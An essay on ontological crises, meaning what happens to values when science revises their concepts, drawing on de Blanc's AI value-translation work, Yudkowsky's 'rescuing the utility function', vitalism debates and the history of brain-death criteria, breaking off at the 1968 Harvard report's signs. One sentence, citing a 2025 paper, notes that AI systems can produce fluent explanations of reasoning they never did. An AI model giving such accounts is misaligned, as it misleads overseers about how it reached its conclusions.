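# Souls, Vital Force and Brain Death: What Happens to Moral Values When Science Revises Their Concepts

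## How a value can lose the thing it was attached to

Advances in mechanical ventilation in the 1950s produced a new kind of patient. A severe injury has permanently stopped the patient's whole brain, including the brain stem, which drives breathing. Without help the patient cannot breathe and the heart would soon fail, but a ventilator pushes air into the lungs, so the heart keeps beating and the skin stays warm. The patient does not react to pain, light or voices, and never will again. This condition is called brain death. Doctors in much of the world may declare these patients dead, though some philosophers, physicians and families hold that they are alive.

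Almost everyone accepts the rule "do not kill", but it is hard to say what the rule protects in this patient. If it protects a living body, and a body lives while its blood circulates, then a surgeon who removes the beating heart for a transplant kills the patient. The surgeon kills no one if the rule protects a being who can think or feel, or might do so again. Two people who had always agreed about killing could disagree here, because no case they had seen required them to say whether they meant the body or the mind.

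Other values have lost the things they were attached to in comparable ways. In much religious and philosophical thought, the soul explained why a human being mattered and a stone did not. A life began to count at ensoulment, when the soul entered the body in the womb, and death was the soul's departure from the body, a view that goes back to Plato. Later philosophers, including John Locke and Derek Parfit, looked to memory and consciousness instead. Many naturalists once thought that a special principle, vital force, made living matter different in kind from dead matter, and this gave people's reverence for life something in nature to refer to. The heartbeat mattered in a more practical way, because when it stopped, families began to mourn, doctors ended treatment and property passed to heirs.

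The definition of death could matter a great deal in court. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the report in which a Harvard Medical School committee proposed a brain-based criterion of death, describes a case from Arkansas. A car crash in 1957 killed Hugh Smith at the scene and left his wife Lucy in a coma. She died in hospital 17 days later. A petitioner argued that the couple had died at the same moment, since both had lost their "power to will" in the crash. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument. It relied on a law dictionary that defined death as a total stoppage of the circulation, and added that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead."

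Biologists eventually dropped the idea of vital force, and people still disagree about the soul. A beating heart and a working brain had always gone together until the ventilator made it possible for the heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. People still held the values they had attached to these concepts, and they had to decide what to do with them.

### Ontological crises

This predicament is usually called an ontological crisis, a term from the theory of artificial agents. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that plans with a model of its environment, which he called its ontology. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state the model allows. If the agent finds a better model, its goal still refers to states of the old one, and it cannot plan until it has worked out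 what the goal means in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not include them at all.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because its possible inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. Most human values also concern the outside world. For example, someone who wants a friend to be alive wants more than the experience of seeing the friend.

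His own proposal is to translate states of the new model, *O*₁, into states of the old one, *O*₀. Let *U* be the agent's utility function on *O*₀. If the agent can build a map φ from each new state to the old state it most resembles, it can give the new state the old one's utility. The combined function, *U* ∘ φ, is defined on every state in the new model. The map may also give probabilities, so that a new state counts as, say, half one old state and half another.

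Everything now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend on how the two models behave and to ignore the labels on their states. He therefore looked for φ together with a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, such that each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model, lets the old model run for one step, and translates the result back. The better that prediction, the better the maps. He also wanted the two models to agree, after translation, on what the agent will sense. The agent picks the maps that make this total as small as possible:

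$$\sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

Here *T*ˣ is a table of the chances of moving from one state to another after action *x*, and *A* is a table of what the agent senses in each state. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they match. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensing terms. The tables do not fit together that way, and the version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

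He tried the method on a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The agent then gets a new model with five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found maps between the models that matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one. The new middle square corresponded to roughly half the old second square and half the old third. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which is the answer most people would have given.

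De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He ended by noting that people also face ontological crises, and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values when they do.

### A toy example: two maps that agree on every old case

A made-up example, much cruder than any real view of death, shows where the case of the ventilated patient differs from that of the corridor. In the old model, a patient is either alive, which has value 1, or dead, which has value 0. The new model has four states, because the brain may or may not be working and the blood may or may not be circulating. There are two natural ways to map the new states onto the old ones. One counts a patient as alive if the blood is circulating, and the other counts a patient as alive if the brain is working.

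| State in the new model | Lasted long enough to notice before ventilators? | Worth if the map follows circulation | Worth if the map follows the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain working, blood circulating | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Brain stopped, blood stopped | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Brain stopped, blood circulating (the ventilated patient) | No | 1 | 0 |
| Brain working, blood stopped | No | 0 | 1 |

The maps agree on every case anyone had met before ventilators but give opposite answers for the ventilated patient. No survey of old deaths, however large, could therefore show which map people had been using. The B.C. Civil Liberties Association's *The Canadian Law Reform Commission's Definition of Death*, a brief on a proposed Canadian statute, notes that in the past people did not come across anyone who had some of the marks of life but lacked the others for any length of time, so it hardly mattered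 which mark defined death. The Harvard committee likewise judged that the absence of a heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate" criterion in earlier times, because a brain without circulation died within minutes.

De Blanc's formula does not settle the matter either. Its sensing terms favour "alive" for the ventilated patient if the agent senses only a pulse, and "dead" if it senses only responses to light and pain. If the agent senses both, the old model treated the patient's combination of readings as impossible, and the formula returns an infinite penalty for either choice. A map that gives probabilities could call the patient half alive. In the corridor, a split of that kind did no harm because both of the old squares that shared the new one were worth 0. The ventilated patient, however, falls between a state worth 1 and a state worth 0, and a surgeon must either remove the heart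 or leave it in place.

*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on giving values to AI systems, uses "transparency" as an example of the same failure. Clear explanations and honest ones used to overlap enough that one word could cover both. But a system that can produce fluent explanations of reasoning it never did can be clear without being honest. A value of "transparency" written down before this was possible doesn't specify which of the two matters, and collecting more judgments in the old vocabulary doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

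In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) studied mathematically when a concept carries over safely. They imagined two agents who predict the same observations but explain them by different hidden variables. They proved that one agent can be sure her variable is recoverable from whatever variable the other uses if and only if hers meets two conditions. Each observation on its own must be enough to reveal it, and once it is known, the observations must carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent.

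In the toy model before ventilators, "alive" qualifies too, because either a pulse or a working brain is enough to show it. Once the model includes ventilated patients, no variable meets both conditions exactly. But "alive" still meets the approximate version of the theorem's conditions across the whole population, because ventilated patients are rare. A concept can therefore translate almost perfectly on average and still give no answer for the few patients people are arguing about.

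### Rescuing the value

Most scientific changes do less damage than this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that people value things like friends and houses, which appear only in high-level descriptions of the world. Physicists can therefore revise their account of atoms without changing what people value. A footnote adds that the same cannot yet be said when the high-level description itself changes. The discovery that living things consist of ordinary chemicals is a low-level change, so people can still value cats and children as they did before. Hearts and brains belong to the high level, so the footnote's caveat applies to the ventilator.

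Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, set out a general policy for such changes in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world outside them to be warm. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing colliding particles, and some of these people conclude in despair that heat does not exist.

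Yudkowsky thinks they have mixed a fact, that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe, with a decision that only a basic ingredient could be worth caring about. Physicists discovered the fact but did not make that decision for them. He holds that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X unless they have some further reason not to. Human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world and do not transfer to a new one by themselves, so this takes deliberate effort, such as habitually imagining warmth whenever one imagines the particles. *Rebinding* means attaching an existing value or emotion in this way to whatever replaces its old object in the new picture. As a rough check on the result, he suggests asking what you would have come to value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it.

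Heat is an easy case because the old concept corresponds to only one thing in the new account. Yudkowsky also considers people who had always valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. When they learn that the two are different, they might decide to value both, or their feelings about one of them might change. The default no longer determines which of these should happen. The ventilated patient is one of these harder cases.

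A different complication arises when people have built a moral theory on top of the feeling, and the theory rests on a factual mistake. The better course then is *rewinding*, which means dropping the theory and re-attaching the older intuition beneath it. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could go back to their plain liking for warmth and attach it to the motion of particles. Valuing the nearest thing to caloric instead, perhaps electricity, would be faithful to the theory but absurd. Yudkowsky's real-life example is a person who believes that "good" means "what God wants" and then stops believing in God. That person need not search for the most godlike thing available, because the sense that some acts are right was there before the theory and can be attached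 to something else.

Arbital's entry leaves open the hard question of how far back to rewind. Some of the moral beliefs people prize most developed around claims that many of them now reject. Christian teaching that God created all souls equal helped to bring about organised opposition to slavery. Someone who rewound past every such belief to the emotions of a small child might not arrive at equal rights again. A similar question arises with the heartbeat. The Harvard committee noted that people once took the heart to be the body's central organ. If they protected the beating heart because of that belief, they can rewind past it as they would past caloric. But rewinding won't help if they are moved by the sight of a warm, breathing body, because that response doesn't depend on a mistaken theory.

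Yudkowsky concedes that logic does not compel anyone to rescue a value. Someone who no longer cares about warmth and has no wish to care again is consistent, and so is someone who values the motion of particles. Since consistency cannot settle which of them a person who is still confused should become, he appeals to that person's own sense that it would be strange to respond to physics by ceasing to care about everything. This may persuade most people about heat, happiness or friendship. It has less force where the value has split, because someone who judges death by the brain and someone who judges it by blood circulation both believe they are being faithful to the original value.

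It is also doubtful that people often carry out a thorough rescue. On one view, they instead keep their values and their everyday picture of persons and objects, and add special rules that bring in the newer science only where they need it. A hospital is patching in this way if it relies on the pulse for almost every death and reserves a brain examination for patients on ventilators. Patching takes little effort, and it spares everyone from deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. But people don't learn what the value was about until they meet a case that none of the rules cover.

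### Definition, criterion and test

Arguments about death are easily confused because people use "definition" for several different things. Bernat, Culver and Gert (1981), in *On the definition and criterion of death*, separated three. The *definition* states what death is, the *criterion* is the general condition that shows it has occurred, and a *test* is the bedside procedure that shows the condition is met. They define death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole, and their criterion is the total and irreversible loss of function in the whole brain. Their test for a patient on a ventilator is a validated examination of the brain, but for most other people the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing is enough.

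After a US presidential commission reported on the definition of death in 1981, Bernat, Culver and Gert returned to the subject in *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*. They objected that the commission had treated a test as a criterion by listing the loss of circulation and breathing beside the loss of brain function. A criterion has to hold in every death and only in death. Anyone can tell that a man flattened by a steamroller is dead, they wrote, but being flattened is not a criterion of death. The loss of natural heartbeat and breathing is not a criterion either, since a man with a pacemaker in an iron lung may have lost both and still be talking to his visitors. *Saving the debate*, a 2025 paper on personhood and death, cites Bernat as also requiring that a criterion be measurable and that legislators be able to write it into a statute.

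Under this scheme, a new test leaves the value attached to the same thing, while a new definition attaches it to something else. A new criterion may do either, depending on whether it picks out the same event as the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives the loss of personhood and the end of the organism's integrated functioning as two possible definitions. People who disagree about the definition can agree on every bedside reading and still disagree about whether the patient has died. A person who defines death as the departure of the soul may accept a brain examination as good evidence that the soul has gone.

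Bernat and colleagues also asked whether the old concept already contained an answer, using a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A hunter walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to face him from the other side. He goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, west, south and east, but not if it means getting behind it. "Going round" had never had one exact sense, and nobody had needed one. Bernat and colleagues thought the ventilator had exposed the same vagueness in "dead". James saw no reason to prefer either sense of "going round", but they held that the end of the organism as a whole was much closer to what people had always meant by death than the absence of breath and pulse.

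The toy example gives some reason to doubt that claim. People's past verdicts fit both maps equally well, so the evidence for what they "always meant" has to come from the reasons they gave, or from what they feel and do when they meet the new case. Both kinds of evidence exist for the soul and the heartbeat, and to some extent for vital force. Three questions help to sort this evidence.

1. What did the value attach to? It may have been the object itself, a theory about the object, or something that always accompanied it.
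2. What changed? Scientists may have shown that the object does not exist or that it consists of something else, or a new machine may have separated things that used to come together.
3. Does the rule that people attach to the successor still forbid what the old rule forbade? A surgeon who could not lawfully take a beating heart under one concept of death may be free to take it under the next, even though both concepts go by the same name.

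## Vital force and the value of life

A corpse and a sleeping man contain the same materials, but the corpse cools and rots while the sleeper stays warm, heals and wakes up. Eighteenth-century vitalists attributed the difference to vital force, but disagreed about what it was. Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician, held in the early 1700s that the soul itself moved the body and kept its perishable materials from decay. Xavier Bichat, a French anatomist, rejected the idea of a single governing soul in physiology. In 1800 he defined life as the sum of the functions that resist death. He thought the body's tissues had vital properties of their own, chiefly sensibility and contractility, which physics and chemistry could not explain.

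The London surgeon John Hunter (1728–1793) treated life as a principle added to matter. John Abernethy, in *Physiological Lectures* (1821), quoted Hunter as saying that this principle prevented the body's chemical decomposition, regulated its temperature and caused its actions. Abernethy, who had attended Hunter's lectures, thought an egg showed all three. A living egg keeps in conditions that would soon rot a dead one, and it resists cold that would freeze a dead one. When a hen sits on it, its contents form themselves into a chick. Scientists later explained these quite different phenomena in different ways and at different times, so vitalism did not end all at once.

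### Abernethy and Lawrence

Abernethy's volume reprints two lectures he gave to the Royal College of Surgeons in 1814 to defend Hunter's theory. He argued that animals and plants differ enormously in structure but carry on the same basic functions, so life cannot depend on structure. He suggested that vital force was electricity or something like it, because electricity is also invisible and can run along a wire without visibly moving the metal. He thought the mind was something further. He held that motions in the nerves can differ only in strength, duration and order, and he found it impossible to believe that they could produce a sensation or an idea. He therefore concluded that a human being consists of inert matter, a principle of life, and something that feels and reasons.

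He makes his moral claim at the end of the second lecture. He thought that philosophers who accepted that life was something invisible added to the body would see equal reason to believe that mind was something added to life. Physiology would then support people's natural belief that they have an independent mind, which he said tends "to produce virtuous, honorable, and useful actions." He had already told his audience that where opinions are uncertain, it is wise to adopt the ones that lead to good conduct. Part of his case for vital force, then, was that believing in it would do people good. But he credited the moral effects to belief in an independent mind, which vital force supported by providing a precedent for an invisible addition to the body.

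The main objections came from William Lawrence, who had become Abernethy's apprentice at sixteen, in 1799, and lived in his house (Aylward, 2019, *Revitalising a Nineteenth Century Debate about Life*). In his own College lectures of 1816, Lawrence attacked Abernethy's theory without naming him. He agreed that most vital functions appear throughout the living world, but pointed out that the degree to which living things perform them varies greatly with their structure. Mental powers, for example, rise with the size and complexity of the brain. He wondered why, if an immaterial mind did the thinking, the brain should be "better fed, clothed, and lodged than any other part".

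Lawrence also looked for evidence in cases where part of the brain was missing. In an 1819 encyclopaedia article, he described a baby with an imperfect cerebrum who lived for six days. The child breathed naturally and often whined, but took no food and showed no voluntary movement. This suggested that voluntary movement needed the missing part but breathing did not. Lawrence rejected the comparison to electricity because nobody knew what electricity was either, and digestion and growth looked nothing like its effects. He wrote that he did not know what caused muscles to contract and could not conjecture.

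Lawrence's critics called him a materialist, and some historians have agreed, but Aylward argues that he was a vitalist of Bichat's kind. Lawrence wrote that living bodies obey physical laws to a great extent but also have "a set of properties altogether different from these". He and Abernethy both thought that life was special, but they disagreed about whether it was something in addition to the living body. If life is a property of tissue, it ends when the tissue decays, whereas Abernethy's invisible principle allowed, by analogy, for a mind that could outlast the body.

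That possibility made a technical dispute a heated moral one. Lawrence joked that the vital principle was meant to restrain vice more strongly than London's magistrates and criminal court could. Abernethy defended himself in further lectures in 1817, and Lawrence replied with a book in 1819. The conservative *Quarterly Review* accused him of turning the College's lecture room into "a school of materialism". In *Cursory observations upon the 'Lectures on physiology'* (1819), Edward Grinfield wrote a series of letters to Lawrence and a last one to his pupils as "one of the people called Christians". Lawrence's defenders compared him to Galileo. Lawrence withdrew his book from circulation to save his reputation.

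After Lawrence withdrew the lectures, a bookseller in the Strand named Smith published them without permission, and Lawrence obtained an injunction against him. In March 1822 Smith's lawyers asked the Court of Chancery to lift it. They argued, according to the *Monthly Repository* (1822), a Unitarian magazine, that nobody could hold copyright in a work that denied Christianity and so offended public policy and morality. Charles Wetherell told the court that on Lawrence's doctrine a man had "no more soul than an oyster". He also said, in the next part of the magazine's report, that the book aimed to establish that death was an eternal sleep and that people would therefore never have to account for what they did in this life. His colleague added that Lawrence had questioned whether everyone descended from Adam and Eve and had called the Flood story a zoological impossibility.

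Lancelot Shadwell, for Lawrence, replied that there were two kinds of materialism. One limits human existence to this world, and he said he would be the last person to defend it. The other holds that the mind cannot exist without the body, but allows that both may exist again when the body rises from the dead. According to the *Monthly Repository*, a second barrister for Lawrence argued that his client's materialism applied only to this life, and read out an affidavit showing that the College had thanked Lawrence for the lectures. Shadwell in effect tied moral accountability to a body that rises again instead of a soul that leaves the body, so the wicked would still face judgment.

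Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, lifted the injunction. He reasoned that the law did not protect books that contradicted Scripture, that Scripture taught the immortality of the soul, and that there was a rational doubt whether Lawrence's book contradicted it. He had reasoned similarly in *Southey v Sherwood And Others* (1817), when he refused to stop a pirated edition of Robert Southey's *Wat Tyler* because of its injurious tendency. Perversely, these rulings let anybody print the books that the court considered too dangerous to protect. Pirates prospered, as *Authors and Their 'Mischievous' Books* recounts, and large numbers of possibly seditious and blasphemous books came out. By 1828 a publisher in Salem, Massachusetts, had issued an edition of Lawrence's *Lectures on physiology, zoology, and the natural history of man*. Lawrence went on to a distinguished career and became Serjeant Surgeon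 to Queen Victoria in 1858.

### How vitalism ended

In 1828, the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using a living body. Chemistry students often learn that this ended vitalism, and McGill University's *A Vital Force*, a short article for general readers, still credits this single experiment with destroying the theory. In *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, Ramberg (2000) traced how this story grew. Wöhler had been trying to make ammonium cyanate, a salt, but got white crystals with none of the properties he expected, which he identified as urea. He told his former teacher, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney, but both men were at least as interested in the fact that urea and ammonium cyanate are different substances containing the same elements in the same proportions. Chemists now call such substances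 isomers.

Berzelius continued to believe in a vital force. In 1837 he wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that carefully described the force and did not mention Wöhler's urea. The earliest known version of the legend appeared in 1843, in a history of chemistry by Hermann Kopp, and even Kopp claimed only that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic compounds. Later writers added that he had also disproved the vital force. A popular history of 1931 portrayed Wöhler as trying repeatedly to refute vitalism until one afternoon "the miracle happened." Ramberg surveyed 33 American textbooks published between 1922 and 1996 and found that 30 mentioned Wöhler and his urea.

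Historians have given two main reasons for doubting the legend. Douglas McKie, a chemist and biographer, objected in 1944 that Wöhler's starting materials came from organic sources. Wöhler had seen this difficulty himself, and told Berzelius that a speculative philosopher of nature would say something organic remained in them. Others replied that an earlier chemist had already made the ingredients from minerals. Timothy Lipman's objection, from the 1960s, applies wherever the ingredients came from. Chemists of Wöhler's time distinguished an organic substance, such as urea, from an organized body, such as a dog. Making urea in a flask shows that urea can form without a vital force, but it doesn't explain how a dog keeps warm, heals and grows from an egg.

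Scientists next found an ordinary explanation for the body's warmth. In 1847 the German physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that energy changes form but its total stays the same. An animal whose vital force produced heat or motion out of nothing would be a perpetual motion machine. In 1894 Max Rubner reported that the heat given off by dogs in a sealed measuring chamber matched the energy they got from food to within about one per cent. This ruled out a vital force that supplied energy, but a vitalist could still say that the force steered the body without supplying any.

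Hans Driesch, a German embryologist, took this way out. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other had grown into half an embryo, as one might expect of a machine that had lost half its parts. In 1891 Driesch shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos until the cells separated, and found that each cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva. He came to think that no machine could do this, because a machine cut in two does not become two whole machines. He concluded that something without parts must guide each piece towards the complete form. He called it *entelechy*, a word from Aristotle, and believed that it added no energy to the embryo and only held back or released changes that were already possible.

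Driesch's result was sound, but his explanation gave other biologists nothing to test. He could say that entelechy had guided an embryo that recovered from an injury and had met an obstacle in one that did not. Meanwhile, biologists learned that each cell of an early embryo carries a full set of genes and develops partly according to signals from its neighbours, which is why a separated cell can form a whole embryo. Driesch had not imagined a machine in which every part holds a copy of the instructions. The same explanation fits Roux's frog cell, which had stayed attached to the dead cell beside it. When a later researcher removed the dead cell, the survivor could form a whole embryo too.

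By the middle of the twentieth century hardly any working biologist appealed to a vital force. They explained life by organization, meaning the way membranes, enzymes and genes arrange ordinary chemicals so that together they do what none of them does alone. Lawrence had used the same word in 1816, but he had been content to say which tissue had which power and to stop there. His successors wanted to know how the tissue did it. (Some defenders of brain death later gave integration a place much like the one Hunter had given the vital principle.)

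### What people had valued

If people had valued living things for their vital force, their ethics should have had a gap once science dropped the idea. The best-known modern ethic of life, Albert Schweitzer's "reverence for life", shows little sign of one. Schweitzer, a theologian and physician who ran a hospital in what is now Gabon, came up with the phrase in 1915 and developed the idea in *Civilization and Ethics* (1923). He began from what each person knows directly, that he is alive and wants to live, among other living things that also want to live. He concluded that it is good to preserve and promote all life, including insects and plants, and bad to destroy or injure it. He knew that nobody can live without destroying other life, so he asked people to do it only when they must. For example, a farmer who has mown a thousand flowers to feed his cows should not knock the head off one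 at the roadside for fun.

Schweitzer wrote of a will to live in everything alive, an idea with roots in Schopenhauer's philosophy, but he did not use it to explain why bodies stay warm or how embryos grow. A sceptic could still call it vital force under another name, since biologists have found no such will in a flower. But Schweitzer thought scientists could describe life in ever finer detail without removing its mystery, so no discovery about urea or sea urchins could have counted against his ethic.

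Medical ethics is more direct evidence of what people had valued. Someone who prized vital force for its own sake should want to keep it in a body for as long as possible. Catholic theologians, who thought human life sacred and killing gravely wrong, rejected that conclusion centuries before vitalism declined. In the 1530s Francisco de Vitoria taught that a sick man need not follow his doctor's advice to live on chicken and partridge, even if he would live longer that way. By the end of that century theologians were distinguishing ordinary means of staying alive, which a patient ought to accept, from extraordinary means, which he may refuse because they are too burdensome or offer too little. Many doctors draw a similar line today when they stop a treatment that only prolongs a patient's dying. They respect the patient's life without accepting a duty to prolong it in all circumstances. This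 does not prove that nobody valued the force, since a person may think something precious and still limit the effort owed to it. But the limits depend on what the treatment does for the patient, without reference to vital force.

People may have valued vital force and then easily transferred that value to organisms when scientists abandoned the concept. Or they may never have cared much about the force, and so had no value to transfer. It is hard to tell which, because vitalists believed every organism had vital force, so protecting one meant protecting the other.

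Abernethy's lectures contain a case that separates them. He described applying electricity to a man's amputated leg and making its muscles contract for some hours. On Hunter's theory, the vital principle made muscles contract, so the leg must still have held some of it. Yet the leg was neither an organism nor still part of one. Abernethy asked whether the muscles could feel anything, thought there was no way to know, and added that the patient would find the idea absurd. He did not ask whether anyone owed the leg protection because it was still, in this sense, alive. He also found the same "irritability of life" in vegetables, which vitalists ate without moral qualms.

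The arguments of 1814 to 1822 also favour the second reading. Abernethy tied virtue to an independent mind, and Wetherell's charge concerned the soul and judgment after death. Neither argued that killing would be less wrong if there were no vital force. Wetherell's silence is weaker evidence than Abernethy's, because Wetherell had to show that the book was irreligious and would have focused on the soul whatever else people feared.

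Nobody measured whether Lawrence's doctrine made anyone behave worse, but legal protection for animals grew as vitalism lost ground. In 1822, the year of Eldon's ruling, Parliament passed Martin's Act against cruelty to horses, sheep and cattle, and in 1876 it required licences for experiments on live animals. Campaigners for such laws appealed mainly to the animals' pain, as Jeremy Bentham had in 1789 when he wrote that the question was whether animals could suffer.

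The second reading therefore fits the surviving arguments better, at least for the surgeons, lawyers and reformers who made them. It may fit other people less well, because young children still explain living things by something much like a vital force, and people may have felt more strongly about the idea at home than in a lecture room or a court.

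## From heartbeat to brain: the 1968 Harvard report and the law that followed

By the 1950s, judges treated the stopping of the heart as the obvious meaning of death. Doctors had settled on that sign only about a century earlier, after a long argument. In the eighteenth century, many people doubted that anyone could reliably tell a corpse from a person in a deep faint. They told stories of people who had revived at their own funerals or clawed at the coffin lid after burial. According to *Premature burial*, a short history of the fear, Lord Chesterfield wrote that all he desired for his burial was "not to be buried alive".

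In 1740 the Paris anatomist Jacques-Bénigne Winslow argued that putrefaction was the only sure sign of death. Many physicians agreed, according to *Defining Death* (1981), a President's Commission report requested by the US Congress. But keeping bodies until they rotted endangered public health, and the idea implied that physicians could not otherwise recognise death. The surgeon Antoine Louis defended the other signs in letters in 1752. Meanwhile, rescuers were showing that people who looked dead could recover. A society founded in Amsterdam in 1767 rewarded attempts to revive the drowned, and a similar one began work in London in 1774. Rescuers warmed the body, blew air into the lungs and sometimes pumped tobacco smoke into the bowels. Each success gave people another reason to doubt that a missing pulse, or a mirror that stayed clear when held to the nose, proved death.

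After René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, doctors could hear a heartbeat too weak to feel. *Dr. Dowler on Death*, an American notice of 1850, recounts that in 1837 a professor in Rome named Manni offered 1,500 francs for the best work on apparent death and how to prevent premature burial. The French Academy of Sciences awarded the prize to Eugène Bouchut, a Paris physician who proposed three immediate signs of death: prolonged silence of the heart, relaxation of all the sphincters, and sinking and clouding of the eyes. The Academy's commission checked these signs against observations of patients and experiments on animals. According to *Apparent Death*, a July 1848 report of its verdict, the commission trusted the heart most and considered death certain if a doctor listened to the chest for five minutes and heard no beat.

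Some doctors were unconvinced. Dowler, in *On the Tests of Death* (1850), criticised Bouchut's essay and observed that philosophers and ordinary people already accepted putrefaction as a certain test. An American pamphlet of 1868, *Health Tract No. 328*, still called decomposition conclusive and reported a new method, which was to hold a candle to the skin and see what came out of the blister. It also described places in Europe where attendants laid out each corpse for several days with a bell rope against its hand, and said that nobody had rung a bell in a hundred years. The public gradually came to trust the stethoscope, as it came to trust doctors.

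Bouchut had asked people to accept a sign of death that appeared days before decay, arguing that a heart silent for five minutes would not start again. Anyone who doubted him could wait for the body to decay. People had feared waking up in a coffin, which suggests that they valued the heartbeat largely as evidence that the person might recover. But none of them had seen a body whose heart beat for days with no chance of waking, so their fears do not show how they would have treated one.

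### How the signs came apart

The old signs of life had occurred together because the brain, lungs and heart depend on one another. A breathing centre in the brain stem sends impulses to the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs. If an injury destroys the centre, a ventilator can replace these impulses. The heart can beat without signals from the brain, so an intact heart can then keep beating.

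The brain often dies because it swells. The skull cannot expand, so the pressure inside it rises until it exceeds the blood pressure, and blood can no longer get in. Blood continues to circulate below the neck. When pathologists opened the skulls of such patients who had spent some days on a ventilator, they found brains that had partly digested themselves. The President's Commission reported that in adults the heart usually stopped within two to ten days despite all treatment.

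Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, met such a patient in 1954, a year before the first mass-produced ventilator. After a massive brain haemorrhage, the patient showed no reflexes, breathing or electrical activity in the brain. According to De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, Schwab's team considered the patient dead despite the beating heart, turned off the ventilator and pronounced death.

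Two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, were more hesitant. In 1959 they described 23 patients who, in Wijdicks's summary, had lost consciousness, brain-stem reflexes and breathing, and had flat electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. All the patients died of cardiac arrest within days, but Mollaret and Goulon would not say that they had already been dead. They asked whether doctors had the right to stop treatment using criteria "that pretend to know the boundary between life and death". In the same year, another French group did write of the "death of the nervous system".

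In 1963 Schwab proposed that doctors could declare death if a patient had no reflexes or movement, no breathing and a flat EEG. By 1968 he had reported on 90 patients who met these conditions. None had survived, and autopsies showed extensive brain destruction in all of them.

Surgeons had meanwhile begun to transplant organs, and an organ deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing through it. At a symposium in London in 1966, the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre said he had used criteria much like Schwab's to declare patients dead before taking their organs. Some colleagues admired his boldness, but others thought the practice ethically suspect.

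Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, but he did not rely on a brain-based criterion of death. The donor was a young woman with a lethal head injury. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes how the team stopped her ventilator and waited for her heart to fail. After five minutes without electrical activity in the heart, a medical examiner pronounced her dead, and Barnard's assistants opened her chest. The French Academy had accepted the same interval in 1848. Even so, a dead woman's heart was now beating in a living man's chest, which made the heartbeat a stranger sign of life than before.

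### What the Harvard committee wrote

Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had written to the dean of Harvard Medical School three months before Barnard's operation, asking to discuss the ethical problems of "the hopelessly unconscious patient". In January 1968 the dean set up a committee of thirteen, chaired by Beecher. Schwab and the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray were members, along with other doctors and scientists, a lawyer, a historian and a professor of social ethics. The committee finished in less than six months, and its report came out on 5 August.

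The Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School began by saying that it meant to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death", and gave two reasons for needing one. Doctors could now keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain was beyond repair, and this placed a great burden on patients, families, hospitals and other people who needed the beds. Obsolete criteria could also "lead to controversy" when surgeons obtained organs for transplantation. The committee then listed four signs:

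1. *No awareness or response.* Even intense pain produces no groan, no withdrawal of a limb and no quickening of the breath.
2. *No movement or breathing.* Physicians watch the patient for at least an hour. If the patient is on a ventilator, they switch it off for three minutes and look for any effort to breathe.
3. *No reflexes.* The pupils are wide and do not react to bright light. The eyes do not move when a doctor turns the head or runs ice water into the ears. The patient does not blink, swallow or yawn, and as a rule tapping the tendons has no effect.
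4. *A flat EEG.* The committee wanted at least ten minutes of recording, with one channel on the heart so that nobody would mistake its signal for the brain's. It treated this sign as confirmation, for use where a machine was available.

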